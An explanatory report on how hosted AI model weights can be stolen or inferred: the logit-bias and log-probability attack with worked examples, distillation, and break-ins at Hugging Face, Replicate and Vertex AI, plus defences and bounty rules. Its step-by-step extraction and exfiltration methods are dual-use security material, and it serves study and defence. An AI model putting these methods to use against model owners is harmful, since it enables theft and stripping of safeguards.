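# Stealing AI model weights, extracting models through queries, and what bug bounties pay for

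## What can be taken from a hosted AI model, and by what routes?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one small unit at a time, well enough to answer questions or write software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spend heavily to train these models, then run them on their own computers and sell access without giving customers the models themselves. Customers use a model through a chat window or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send queries to the company's servers and receive answers.

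A model consists of an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the design, such as the number of layers of computation and their sizes. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Anyone who has both can run the model without the company that trained it, so companies with leading models usually publish neither. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out even the model's size, and that Google withheld the same details of PaLM 2. Companies usually cite competition, because training is so expensive, and safety, because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it.

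Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the company often hides this reasoning from customers too. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see the final response, a summary of the reasoning and the model's interactions with tools. OpenAI withholds the exact reasoning because it can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training someone else's model.

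A company that hosts a model sells the model's answers and keeps the weights secret. But every answer is computed from those weights and contains information about some of them.

### From a hidden vector to the next word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it draws them from a fixed vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues give a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and about 100,000 for GPT-4. Given a prompt, the model passes it through all its layers and ends with a single list of numbers, the hidden vector. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, *h*. A final grid of weights, the projection matrix **W**, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and *h* columns. Multiplying the hidden vector by **W** gives one raw score per token, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits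 into probabilities. In symbols, for a prompt *p*:

probabilities = softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*))

where *g*(*p*) is the hidden vector that the rest of the model computes from the prompt.

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which gives 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum, 171.2. The probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The model picks a token, typically at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

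A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these probabilities. In the example, the three log-probabilities are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14. They are exactly 2 apart, as the logits are, because taking the logarithm of softmax subtracts the same quantity from every logit. Anyone who sees the log-probabilities of some tokens therefore knows the logits of those tokens, except for a constant that they all share.

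Some APIs return a few log-probabilities along with the text, because developers use them to judge how sure the model was. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned the logits for the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) gives a limit of the five most likely tokens at each position. *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, in OpenAI's Java library documentation, gives a limit of 20, which is one in 5,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers get no log-probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

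These numbers matter because of the shape of **W**. In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, *h* is 4,096, so all 32,000 logits are mixtures of the same 4,096 values. An outsider who gathers enough complete sets of logits can detect that redundancy, count *h*, and work out **W**, up to an ambiguity that no query can remove. In that model, **W** has about 131 million entries, roughly 2% of the parameters.

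### Copying the weights, inferring them, or training on the answers

Weight exfiltration means copying a model's weights out of the systems that hold them. The weights are stored in files called checkpoints and in the memory of the machines that serve customers. An outsider has to gain access to those systems, perhaps with an employee's password or through a flaw in the serving software, while an insider may already have access. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) gives the example of a storage account with the wrong access settings. 0DIN's *Security Boundaries*, which lists the kinds of finding that a bounty programme for AI models recognises, gives the example of an exploit against the infrastructure that serves the model.

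A stolen copy of the weights behaves as the original model does because the numbers are the same. Whoever holds it can run it without an account, usage limits or the company's filters. They can also train it further, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. They need suitable hardware and a way to rebuild the architecture, though much of that can be worked out from the shapes of the arrays in the file. The company cannot recall the stolen copy.

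Companies protect model weights as they would any valuable file. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown software flaws without a person directing each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the restrictions that followed. Encryption helps protect a checkpoint from someone who gains access to the file, but it doesn't stop a customer from extracting information about the model through queries.

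In query-based extraction, an outsider opens an account, sends carefully chosen queries, and solves for unknown parameters from the responses. Success depends on how much numerical detail the API returns. Carlini and colleagues' attack worked where an API returned log-probabilities or let users apply a "logit bias", an amount added to the logits of particular tokens. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole projection matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unavoidable ambiguity.

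The attack gives an outsider only a fragment of the model, which will not run on its own. Khilar (2026), in the primer *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, writes that nobody expects to copy a model with billions of parameters this way, and that the surprise was recovering one piece exactly and cheaply. The fragment reveals the model's width, which often goes with its total size, and it may help with later attacks. Carlini and colleagues assumed an outsider who learns only from the model's answers. Someone who shares a physical server with the model can learn more about its architecture. In earlier work that Carlini and colleagues cite, an attacker in that position recovered the sizes of all the hidden layers.

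Distillation aims to copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. The distiller sends prompts to the stronger model and trains a different model to produce similar answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying a model's ability to grade text, describes an earlier attack of this kind called Model Leeching. Model Leeching used a prompt template for one task to collect replies from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo, then used those replies to train RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model, on the same task. The attack needed only the text of the replies. Log-probabilities would have helped because they carry more information per answer, but distillation is still possible through an API that doesn't return them.

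The distiller needs accounts, money for queries and a model of their own to train. They end up with new weights, possibly in a different architecture, but don't learn the original's parameters. The new model may match the old one on the tasks in the training data and lag elsewhere. It also may not inherit the original's safeguards. This is OpenAI's main stated worry, because a model that learns cybersecurity skills from another may help with attacks that the original would have refused to assist.

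Developers also routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for their customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, but accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. The technique is the same in both cases, so the dispute is about permission.

Hidden reasoning complicates the division because it is secret, yet outsiders can go after it without breaking in. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated their exchanges with the model to get at its protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. That reasoning is valuable mainly as material for distillation.

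### What people mean by "model extraction"

Security writers use "extraction", "stealing" and "theft" for different subsets of these acts. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses "extraction" only for distillation, which is training a copycat model on query results. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for both copying a model's abilities and recovering its parameters or architecture. *JudgeStealer* makes nearly the same distinction and calls the two kinds functionality extraction and component extraction. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillation as the extraction of "proprietary functionalities and capabilities" and doesn't suggest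 that anyone recovered weights.

Microsoft's terminology is the oddest. Its 2023 post defined "model stealing" as inferring a model's architecture or weights by interacting with it. Its later classification calls this "Model Theft" and keeps roughly the same definition, but the example it gives is an attacker who uses only the model's responses to build a functionally equivalent copy, which need not contain any of the original weights. Microsoft classifies taking the weights from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure, not "Model Theft".

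The phrase "functionally equivalent" has a narrower meaning in the research literature. Carlini and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish copying for accuracy from copying for fidelity. If a model sorts photographs into categories, an accurate copy gets about as many right as the original does, while a faithful copy gives every photograph the same label as the original, even when that label is wrong. Strictly speaking, a functionally equivalent copy is the faithful kind, and people who distill a model from its text answers usually aim for a looser match.

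Terms that name the specific act are safest, because two people who agree that a company should pay bounties for "model extraction" may mean different things. Weight exfiltration means copying the stored weight files. Query-based extraction means working out a model's parameters or architecture from its answers. Distillation, unless otherwise specified, means training on another company's outputs without its permission.

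### Bounties and contracts

Companies respond to these acts partly with money and partly with contract law. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them under published rules. Its scope is the set of systems and kinds of finding that it accepts. Companies can disagree about the same finding. For example, 0DIN lists extracting a system prompt, the standing instructions a company places ahead of the user's message, as a low-severity finding. Microsoft named it as a vulnerability in its 2023 post but no longer counts it as one.

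Looking for security flaws often involves doing some of what a criminal would do. Many bounty programmes therefore include a safe harbor, the company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Everyone else is bound by the terms of service, the contract users accept to use the product, and may lose their accounts if they break it.

Some AI companies offer bounties for reports of ways to access their stored model weights, and some bounty rules also cover weights inferred through queries. Companies usually respond to distillation by banning accounts. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation campaigns, according to *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

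It is unclear why a company would pay for a report of query-based extraction but close the account of someone who uses distillation to make a copycat model. The difference between breaking into a computer and breaking a contract does not explain it, because both methods use an account and a series of queries, and OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues showed them the extraction attack. The size of the loss does not seem to explain it either. The projection matrix that extraction recovers might be 2% of a model and cannot answer questions, whereas RAND rates the consequences of a copycat model as high and the difficulty of making one as low to moderate.

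## How can queries reveal a model's parameters, and how far does this go?

Query-based extraction is older than large language models. The customer chooses the input and sees the answer, so if the form of the calculation is public, each answer gives an equation in which only the parameters are unknown. For a simple enough model, a few of these equations determine the parameters exactly.

### Three queries for three parameters

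Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, tried this on the commercial prediction services of the time. Their simplest target was logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether an email is spam. It describes each case by *d* numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and converts the total *t* into a probability. With two inputs:

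probability = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*t*)), where *t* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*

The conversion runs backwards just as easily, since *t* = ln(probability / (1 − probability)). A service that returns the probability therefore gives away *t*, and *t* is a linear equation in the weights and the bias. Suppose the secret weights are 2 and −1 and the secret bias is 0.5. An outsider sends three queries:

| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | Total *t* | What the equation gives |
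|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | *b* = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | *w*₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | *w*₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

In general, *d* + 1 queries determine *d* weights and a bias, and almost any *d* + 1 inputs will work. Tramèr and colleagues trained models of this kind on public data and extracted every one, using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. On Google's platform, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The price depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of training data, which is a problem for a company that pays for the data up front and hopes to recover the cost through query fees.

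They also attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, using models they had trained in their own accounts as targets. Between 650 and 4,013 queries were enough to produce copies that matched the originals on all tested inputs. Some of the BigML models were decision trees, which sort a case by a series of questions and have no equation to solve. For these, the researchers used the confidence score to identify the route an input had taken through the tree, then varied one feature of the input at a time to find where the route changed.

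Neural networks are harder to extract because their equations are not linear. Tramèr and colleagues copied a network with 2,225 parameters by adjusting a guess at the parameters until its probabilities matched the ones the network returned. With 11,125 queries, five for each parameter, the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Returning only the predicted category and hiding the probability doesn't always prevent extraction. The researchers still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of possible inputs despite this defence, though some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

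### Exact copies of small networks

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguished accuracy from fidelity, and later research on language models adopted the distinction. They measured fidelity, the copy's agreement with the original model, over a chosen range of inputs, so a high-fidelity copy may still differ from the original on other inputs. Functional equivalence is the extreme case, in which the two models agree on every possible input.

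Even a functionally equivalent copy need not contain the same numbers as the original. In a simple network, a ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving all the weights that lead out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, as does listing the neurons in a different order. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can therefore find the set of interchangeable networks that includes the original, but can't tell which one the company uses.

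Some networks would take too many queries to extract in practice. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that return zero for almost every input, so an outsider has to find the rare inputs that give a nonzero output. For such a network with 30 neurons and inputs that each take 256 possible values, their theorem implies on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. These networks are deliberate worst cases, and a network trained for a practical task is usually easier to extract.

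As the input to a ReLU network changes gradually, the output follows a straight line until a neuron switches on or off, and there the line bends. The size of the bend depends on that neuron's weights, so an outsider can look for bends, measure the slope on each side by comparing the answers to nearly identical inputs, and work out the weights one neuron at a time. Jagielski and colleagues recovered the weights of two-layer networks this way, apart from rearrangements that don't affect the output, provided the answers came back in double precision (about 16 significant digits).

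Later work extracted deeper networks. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, defined two networks as equivalent if their outputs differed by no more than a set margin on all but a small share of inputs. For some of the extracted networks, the margin was 2⁻⁴⁵, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the share was one input in a billion.

None of this carries over to a commercial language model. Its inputs are discrete tokens, so an attacker cannot change them by tiny amounts to measure a slope. It generally uses smoother functions than ReLU and contains components that these attacks cannot handle. It is also many orders of magnitude larger, and its API returns numbers of limited precision. Carlini and colleagues admit that most researchers, including themselves, had dismissed precise extraction from such models as impractical.

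### The rank of a stack of answers

Their attack of March 2024 begins at the output end, where only a multiplication by the projection matrix **W** separates the hidden vector from the logits. A toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, A to D, is enough to show how the attack works:

| Token | Row of **W** | Logits, prompt 1 | Logits, prompt 2 | Logits, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
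| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The hidden vectors for the three prompts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1). For example, the logit for token D and prompt 1 is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. An outsider sees only the three columns of logits, not **W** or the hidden vectors.

The third column equals the first minus the second. A fourth prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because any hidden vector of length 2 is a mixture of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The rank of a stack is the largest number of columns you can pick from it so that none is a mixture of the others. Here the rank stays at 2, the hidden dimension, however many prompts the outsider sends. If the columns had been unrelated lists of four numbers, the rank would have risen to 4.

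A real stack has thousands of columns and contains rounding errors, so the outsider uses a standard procedure called singular value decomposition. It finds perpendicular directions that together account for all the columns and gives each one a singular value, which measures how much of the data lies along that direction. For the toy stack, the singular values are about 8.9, 4.0 and 0. In practice, rounding turns the zeros into very small numbers, so the outsider looks for the point where the values drop sharply.

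Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six open models whose sizes are public. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden dimension of 2,048, it gave 2,047. The result was exact or off by one for five of the six models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a published dimension of 768. The method gave 757 because the model uses only 757 directions at ordinary numerical precision.

The same columns also give the matrix. Placing the first two side by side makes a grid with rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This grid equals **W** · **G**, where **G** is the two-by-two matrix whose columns are the unknown hidden vectors for prompts 1 and 2. The decomposition does this with all the columns at once, which reduces the rounding error.

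The outsider can't find **G** from the answers, because a different model whose projection matrix is **W** · **G**, and whose hidden vector for prompt 1 is (1, 0), also returns 3, 1, 4 and 5. The outsider can still learn facts that hold for every possible **G**. For example, row C is the sum of rows A and B in the stolen grid, just as it is in **W**. The outsider therefore learns how the model relates its tokens to one another, but not the coordinates it uses.

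Most language models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last step, so the possible vectors lie on a sphere. **W** stretches that sphere into an ellipsoid, and the logits must lie on its surface. Fitting the ellipsoid narrows **G** to a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues proved that, under some formal assumptions, no attack using logits alone can do better, though their efficient algorithm did not narrow **G** this far. Khilar fitted the ellipsoid for a toy model with 64 dimensions and recovered **W** to the limit of the computer's precision, apart from the rotation or reflection.

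### How a few log-probabilities become a full set of logits

The outsider in the toy example had every logit, whereas customers of a commercial API got, at best, the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. They can work out the missing information if they can also set a logit bias. Developers use this option to discourage a word or force an answer into a fixed format, and OpenAI allowed values between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request.

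Suppose the toy API returns only the top two log-probabilities. For prompt 1, where A, B, C and D have logits of 3, 1, 4 and 5, it would return log-probabilities only for D and C. The outsider adds a bias of 10 to A, which raises its logit to 13, so the top two are now A and D. Their log-probabilities differ by 8, because differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits. Subtracting the bias of 10 leaves −2, so A's true logit is 2 below D's. The same query with the bias on B shows that B's logit is 4 below D's. The outsider still doesn't know the constant that all the logits share, but the attack works without it.

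When an API returns five log-probabilities per query, one is for the reference token and the other four are for new tokens. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Measuring the hidden dimension takes far fewer queries per prompt, because any subset of tokens larger than the hidden dimension is enough to find the rank of the logit matrix. For a model with 1,024 dimensions, that means a little over 1,024 tokens for each of a little over 1,024 prompts, or roughly 262,000 queries at four tokens each.

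Carlini and colleagues also found attacks that need less information from the API. If it returns no log-probabilities, the outsider can raise the bias on a token until the model switches to choosing it. The bias needed gives the gap between that token's logit and the top one. Their best version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, against a quarter of a query for the method above, and was slightly less precise. They also designed an attack for an API that returns a single log-probability and permits only a bias of 0 or −1, but its results were much rougher. All these methods depend on the bias option, which Anthropic had never offered, so its models were not vulnerable to them.

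### What the 2024 attacks recovered

With OpenAI's advance permission, Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on five of its production models. They recovered the full matrix of two and only the size of the other three, so the matrix costs for those three are estimates:

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
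| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The stolen matrices of ada and babbage matched the real ones almost exactly after the researchers corrected for **G**, which they could do only by comparing the stolen matrices with the real ones. In the same data, both models showed the trace of LayerNorm, a common method of rescaling the hidden vector. LayerNorm removes one dimension, so its trace differs slightly from that of RMSNorm, another common method.

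Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness at about the same time. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from a different version of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. The researchers told the copies apart by the gap between the two most likely tokens and kept each copy's data separate.

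The singular values dropped off between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues still guessed a hidden dimension of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate. About 500 corrupted outputs among the 6,000 would explain the difference.

That guess is less certain than the measurement, because designers often choose sizes that aren't powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions, GPT-2 XL has 1,600, and two of the LLaMA models have 5,120 and 6,656. A size of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the data even if no outputs were corrupted. OpenAI keeps its confirmed figures for the other versions secret, so nobody outside the company can check. Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the model has about seven billion parameters, the usual total for models that are 4,096 wide. They allowed that the total could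 be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The two groups also disagreed about whether the leak needed fixing. Carlini and colleagues treated it as a vulnerability, although they saw no immediate practical consequences from losing this one layer. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies might prefer to leave it open, because the subspace in which a model's logits lie works as a fingerprint that customers can use to detect unannounced changes to the model. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the company has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the subspace changes as well, the company has retrained the last layer too.

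### Why the attack stops after one layer

The stolen layer is a very small part of a large model. The largest GPT-3 model, whose dimensions OpenAI published in 2020, has a hidden dimension of 12,288, a vocabulary of 50,257 and 175 billion parameters. Its projection matrix has 12,288 × 50,257 entries, about 618 million, which is 0.35% of the total. The outsider would not have even this layer in its original form, because **G**, with another 151 million entries, would be unknown. The share falls as models grow, because the projection matrix grows in proportion to the hidden dimension while most of the other matrices grow with its square.

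Carlini and colleagues say their attack probably can't be extended to the whole model, at least not directly. It works because the model's last step is purely linear. The earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, and even one of these invalidates the rank argument the attack relies on.

In a June 2026 paper, Khilar offers an explanation of why nobody had got further. The paper examines a toy model with one nonlinear layer below the last, in which the inputs occupy only 8 of 64 dimensions. Of the 2,048 weights in that layer's first matrix, 1,792 act only on directions that the inputs never take, so they have no effect on any output and queries cannot reveal them. Queries also cannot determine whether the layer has 32 neurons or 34, because both versions can give identical outputs.

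This is good evidence that the original numbers can't be recovered, but much weaker evidence against making a functional copy. The 1,792 weights are unrecoverable because they don't affect the model's behavior, so someone who wants a model that behaves the same way can fill them in at random. Khilar leaves open whether the weights that do matter can be found for a full-sized model.

According to *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025), Liu and Moitra proved that an outsider can steal any low-rank language model through queries, under theoretical assumptions about how the queries work. Low rank here describes the model's entire pattern of predictions, which is a far stronger condition than a narrow last layer, and a proof of this type doesn't give a method that anyone could run against a commercial API.

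Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to find **G** for the last layer. Companies usually store the weights of large models rounded to 4 or 8 bits each, and only the right **G** should turn the stolen grid into properly rounded numbers. Searching for it is intractable in general, though particular cases might be easier.

### Closing the leak, and who pays for it

Carlini and colleagues, and Finlayson and colleagues, went through the possible defences. Most of them take something away from ordinary customers:

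| Change | Effect on the attack | What customers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the logit bias | Blocks it | A way to steer the model towards or away from chosen tokens, for instance to keep it to a format |
| Replace the bias with a list of banned tokens | Blocks it | Finer adjustments; banning a word still works |
| Remove log-probabilities but keep the bias | Makes it about ten times as expensive | A measure of how sure the model was |
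| Refuse requests that use both | Makes it about ten times as expensive | Only the combination |
| Add random noise to the logits | Weakens it, or stops it with enough noise | Accurate probabilities and perhaps some quality |
| Cap the number of bias queries per prompt | Stops the outsider from collecting enough logits | Some privacy, since the company must track queries across accounts |
| Redesign the last layer | Removes the redundancy that the attack relies on | Nothing directly, but the company has to train and run a costlier model |

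OpenAI and Google chose to restrict requests that combine the bias with log-probabilities. This does the least damage to customers but leaves the attack possible at a higher price. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out a problem with relying on price. The expensive part is mapping the subspace that contains the logits, and an outsider has to do that only once. In their example, with an API that returns five log-probabilities, recovering a complete set of probabilities takes 25,000 queries before the mapping and about 800 after it. One person could publish the map, and everyone else could use it until the company changed the last layer. Removing the bias avoids this problem, because Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering complete outputs without it.

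A ban list seems like a good compromise if its length is limited. A customer who could ban any number of tokens and still see log-probabilities could ban the top few, read the next few, and repeat this down the vocabulary.

Adding noise to the logits hides a model's weights better than its width. In Khilar's toy model, the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise, but even noise as large as the logits did not stop the outsider from counting the 64 dimensions. Hiding the width takes a more deliberate defence. Carlini and colleagues proposed adding fake columns to **W** and feeding them random numbers, and in a demonstration they made the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small look like 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes another way to hide the width, which borrows from watermarking, the practice of making small, systematic changes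 to the logits so that someone can later recognise a model's text.

### Estimating size when the numbers are gone

These attacks relied on the APIs of early 2024, and companies have since restricted much of the access they used. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reported that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, for a few models and through awkward workarounds. That was a problem for the paper's own proposal, which uses the ellipsoid on which a model's logits lie to identify the model that produced an output. GPT-6 Astra returns no log-probabilities.

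Researchers have responded by trying to recover less of the model. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and Fanti, 2026) describes an attack called NightVision, which estimates a model's width, depth and total number of parameters. The usual rank calculation needs the logits of the same tokens for every prompt, but an API that shows only the most likely tokens returns a different set each time. NightVision therefore uses prompts designed to make the same tokens the most likely. It then estimates the depth and parameter count from the width and the delay before the first token arrives, since a deeper model has more layers to run before it can answer.

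The delay is a side channel, which leaks information through how a system runs, not through the content of its answers. Anyone who can send a query can measure the delay without running code on the same server.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models, whose true dimensions are known. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. For models with more than three billion parameters, its estimates of depth and parameter count were within 53% of the true values. With a 23% error, a model 4,096 wide might be estimated at 3,150 or 5,040, whereas the 2024 attack would have given 4,096 or a number next to it. Timing a commercial service is likely to be harder, because the delay depends on the company's hardware and on how many other customers are waiting. NightVision's first step also needs log-probabilities, so the method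 as described doesn't work on an API that doesn't provide them.

Two other approaches need only text. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives a model fragments of famous works, such as scripture and classic novels, and measures how often it predicts the next word correctly. Nearly every developer trains on these texts, and a model can memorise only so much per parameter, so good recall implies a minimum size. The method cannot give an upper limit, because a large model may have memorised less than it could. It ranked commercial models from the same company in the expected order of size. It also suggested that some developers had greatly increased their models' size from one generation to the next, while others had kept theirs under a limit.

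*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how many facts it knows. Ordinary benchmark scores are unsuitable because models of a given size keep improving. The paper cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, so that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can reason as well as one with 70 billion did in 2023. The research group Epoch AI has estimated size from a model's price and speed, but such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

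All of these methods give only a rough estimate of a model's size, and none recovers any weights. For a current model behind an API without log-probabilities, no published method lets an outsider recover parameters from any layer before the last. Recovering even the last layer would require an API that still accepts a logit bias, and many times as many queries as in 2024.

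## How are weights stolen by breaking in, and have bounties paid for such findings?

Queries recover so little that anyone who wants all the weights of a current commercial model has to get access to where they are stored. A thief avoids the cost of training, for which *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running an already trained model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

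The weights of a leading model fill terabytes of storage, which helps defenders because a thief has to move a lot of data without anyone noticing. Most employees can also do their jobs through an interface that answers queries without giving them the weights. The architecture is harder to keep secret because more people need to know it and an engineer can memorize it.

### Ordinary ways to reach the weights

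Most of the methods for breaking in and stealing weights would work equally well on a bank's customer records. Cloud companies keep files in named areas called buckets or storage accounts, each with settings that control who may read it. If an administrator leaves the settings too open, a stranger can download a checkpoint. Microsoft classifies this as ordinary information disclosure, and classifies changes to the stored weights as tampering. Both categories existed before the company added any for AI, so someone who finds either problem can report it without arguing that AI models need special rules.

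Attackers can also steal weights through serving software, since anyone who takes control of it can usually read the weights it holds in memory. The cloud security company Wiz found flaws that allow this in Triton, NVIDIA's open-source software for running AI models. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes an attack that starts with a minor information leak and ends with control of the server. According to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers*, Wiz told NVIDIA about the flaws in May 2025. NVIDIA has since patched them. Wiz listed model theft as a possible consequence, not as something that had happened.

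A thief with an engineer's stolen password, or a job that already gives access to checkpoints, can take weights without exploiting a software flaw. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed about how feasible many attacks were, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

### What researchers have reached on shared platforms

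Companies that host other people's models also risk running a stranger's code when they load a model. Developers often save Python models in a format called pickle, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run while the model is loading. If the barriers between customers are weak, one customer can use such a file to reach another customer's model.

In April 2024, Wiz reported this weakness at Hugging Face, a site where people publish and run models. Its researchers copied a legitimate model, altered it so that loading it gave them a remote command line, uploaded it as a private model and asked the site to run it. From inside, they collected credentials and exploited common configuration mistakes to reach other customers' models and datasets. Hugging Face said it had fixed all the issues.

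The same trick gave Wiz a different kind of access at Replicate, another hosting company. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* explains that the uploaded model shared a network with a trusted program that fetched customers' requests from a queue. The researchers had no password for the queue, so they inserted commands into a connection that was already logged in. To prove that they could interfere with another customer, they took a request from a second account of their own out of the queue, redirected its results to their server and put it back. The server received the prompt and the answer, and they showed that it could also alter the answer.

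An attacker could have queried customers' private models this way. That is a serious breach, but it exposes a model's answers, not its weights.

In *Shared network vulnerability disclosure*, a post on Replicate's blog, nickstenning, philandstuff and zeke (2024) wrote that the company fixed the problem within 24 hours of speaking with Wiz, just over two weeks after the first report. They found no evidence that anyone else had known of the flaw. They also admitted that Replicate already knew it needed to encrypt the traffic, but thought the isolation between programs gave it more time. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (2025), a set of slides from the Black Hat security conference, shows researchers reaching Replicate's queue again through a different flaw, which let a container, a software package meant to run in isolation, open the files of the machine it ran on.

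*ModeLeak* (2024) describes how Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, copied weights from Vertex AI, though only its own. Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. The researchers deployed a poisoned model in a test project. It ran under an account with read-only permissions, which were enough to download every other model deployed in the project. They also copied the adapters of fine-tuned language models, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a base model, although Google had disabled the export button for these models. Google has since fixed the flaws.

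That attack depended on the victim installing a poisoned model. To exploit a flaw that Unit 42 reported in March 2026, an attacker needed only the ID of the victim's project, which is often public. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) explains that if a customer uploaded a model without choosing a bucket, Google's software built a bucket name from the project ID and the region. No two buckets in Google Cloud can have the same name, so an attacker could create that bucket first. The software checked that the bucket existed but not who owned it, so it sent the model to the attacker's bucket.

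This already gave the attacker a copy of the uploaded model. The attacker could then replace the original with a poisoned version before Google's system collected it. In Unit 42's test, the system collected the file about 2.5 seconds after the upload, and an automatic script made the swap after 1.4 seconds. When the researchers deployed the poisoned model, it sent them a credential that let them read other deployed models, including one complete model with its trained weights. Google gave the report its top severity rating. It added a random string to the bucket names in March and an ownership check in April. According to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026), Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

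These cases involve models that customers had uploaded or fine-tuned, not a leading company's flagship model. Wiz and Palo Alto Networks sell cloud security products, so they benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. Their demonstrations are better evidence than their warnings about what an attacker might have done, and the owners of the affected systems made changes in response.

### Leaks and thefts outside the tests

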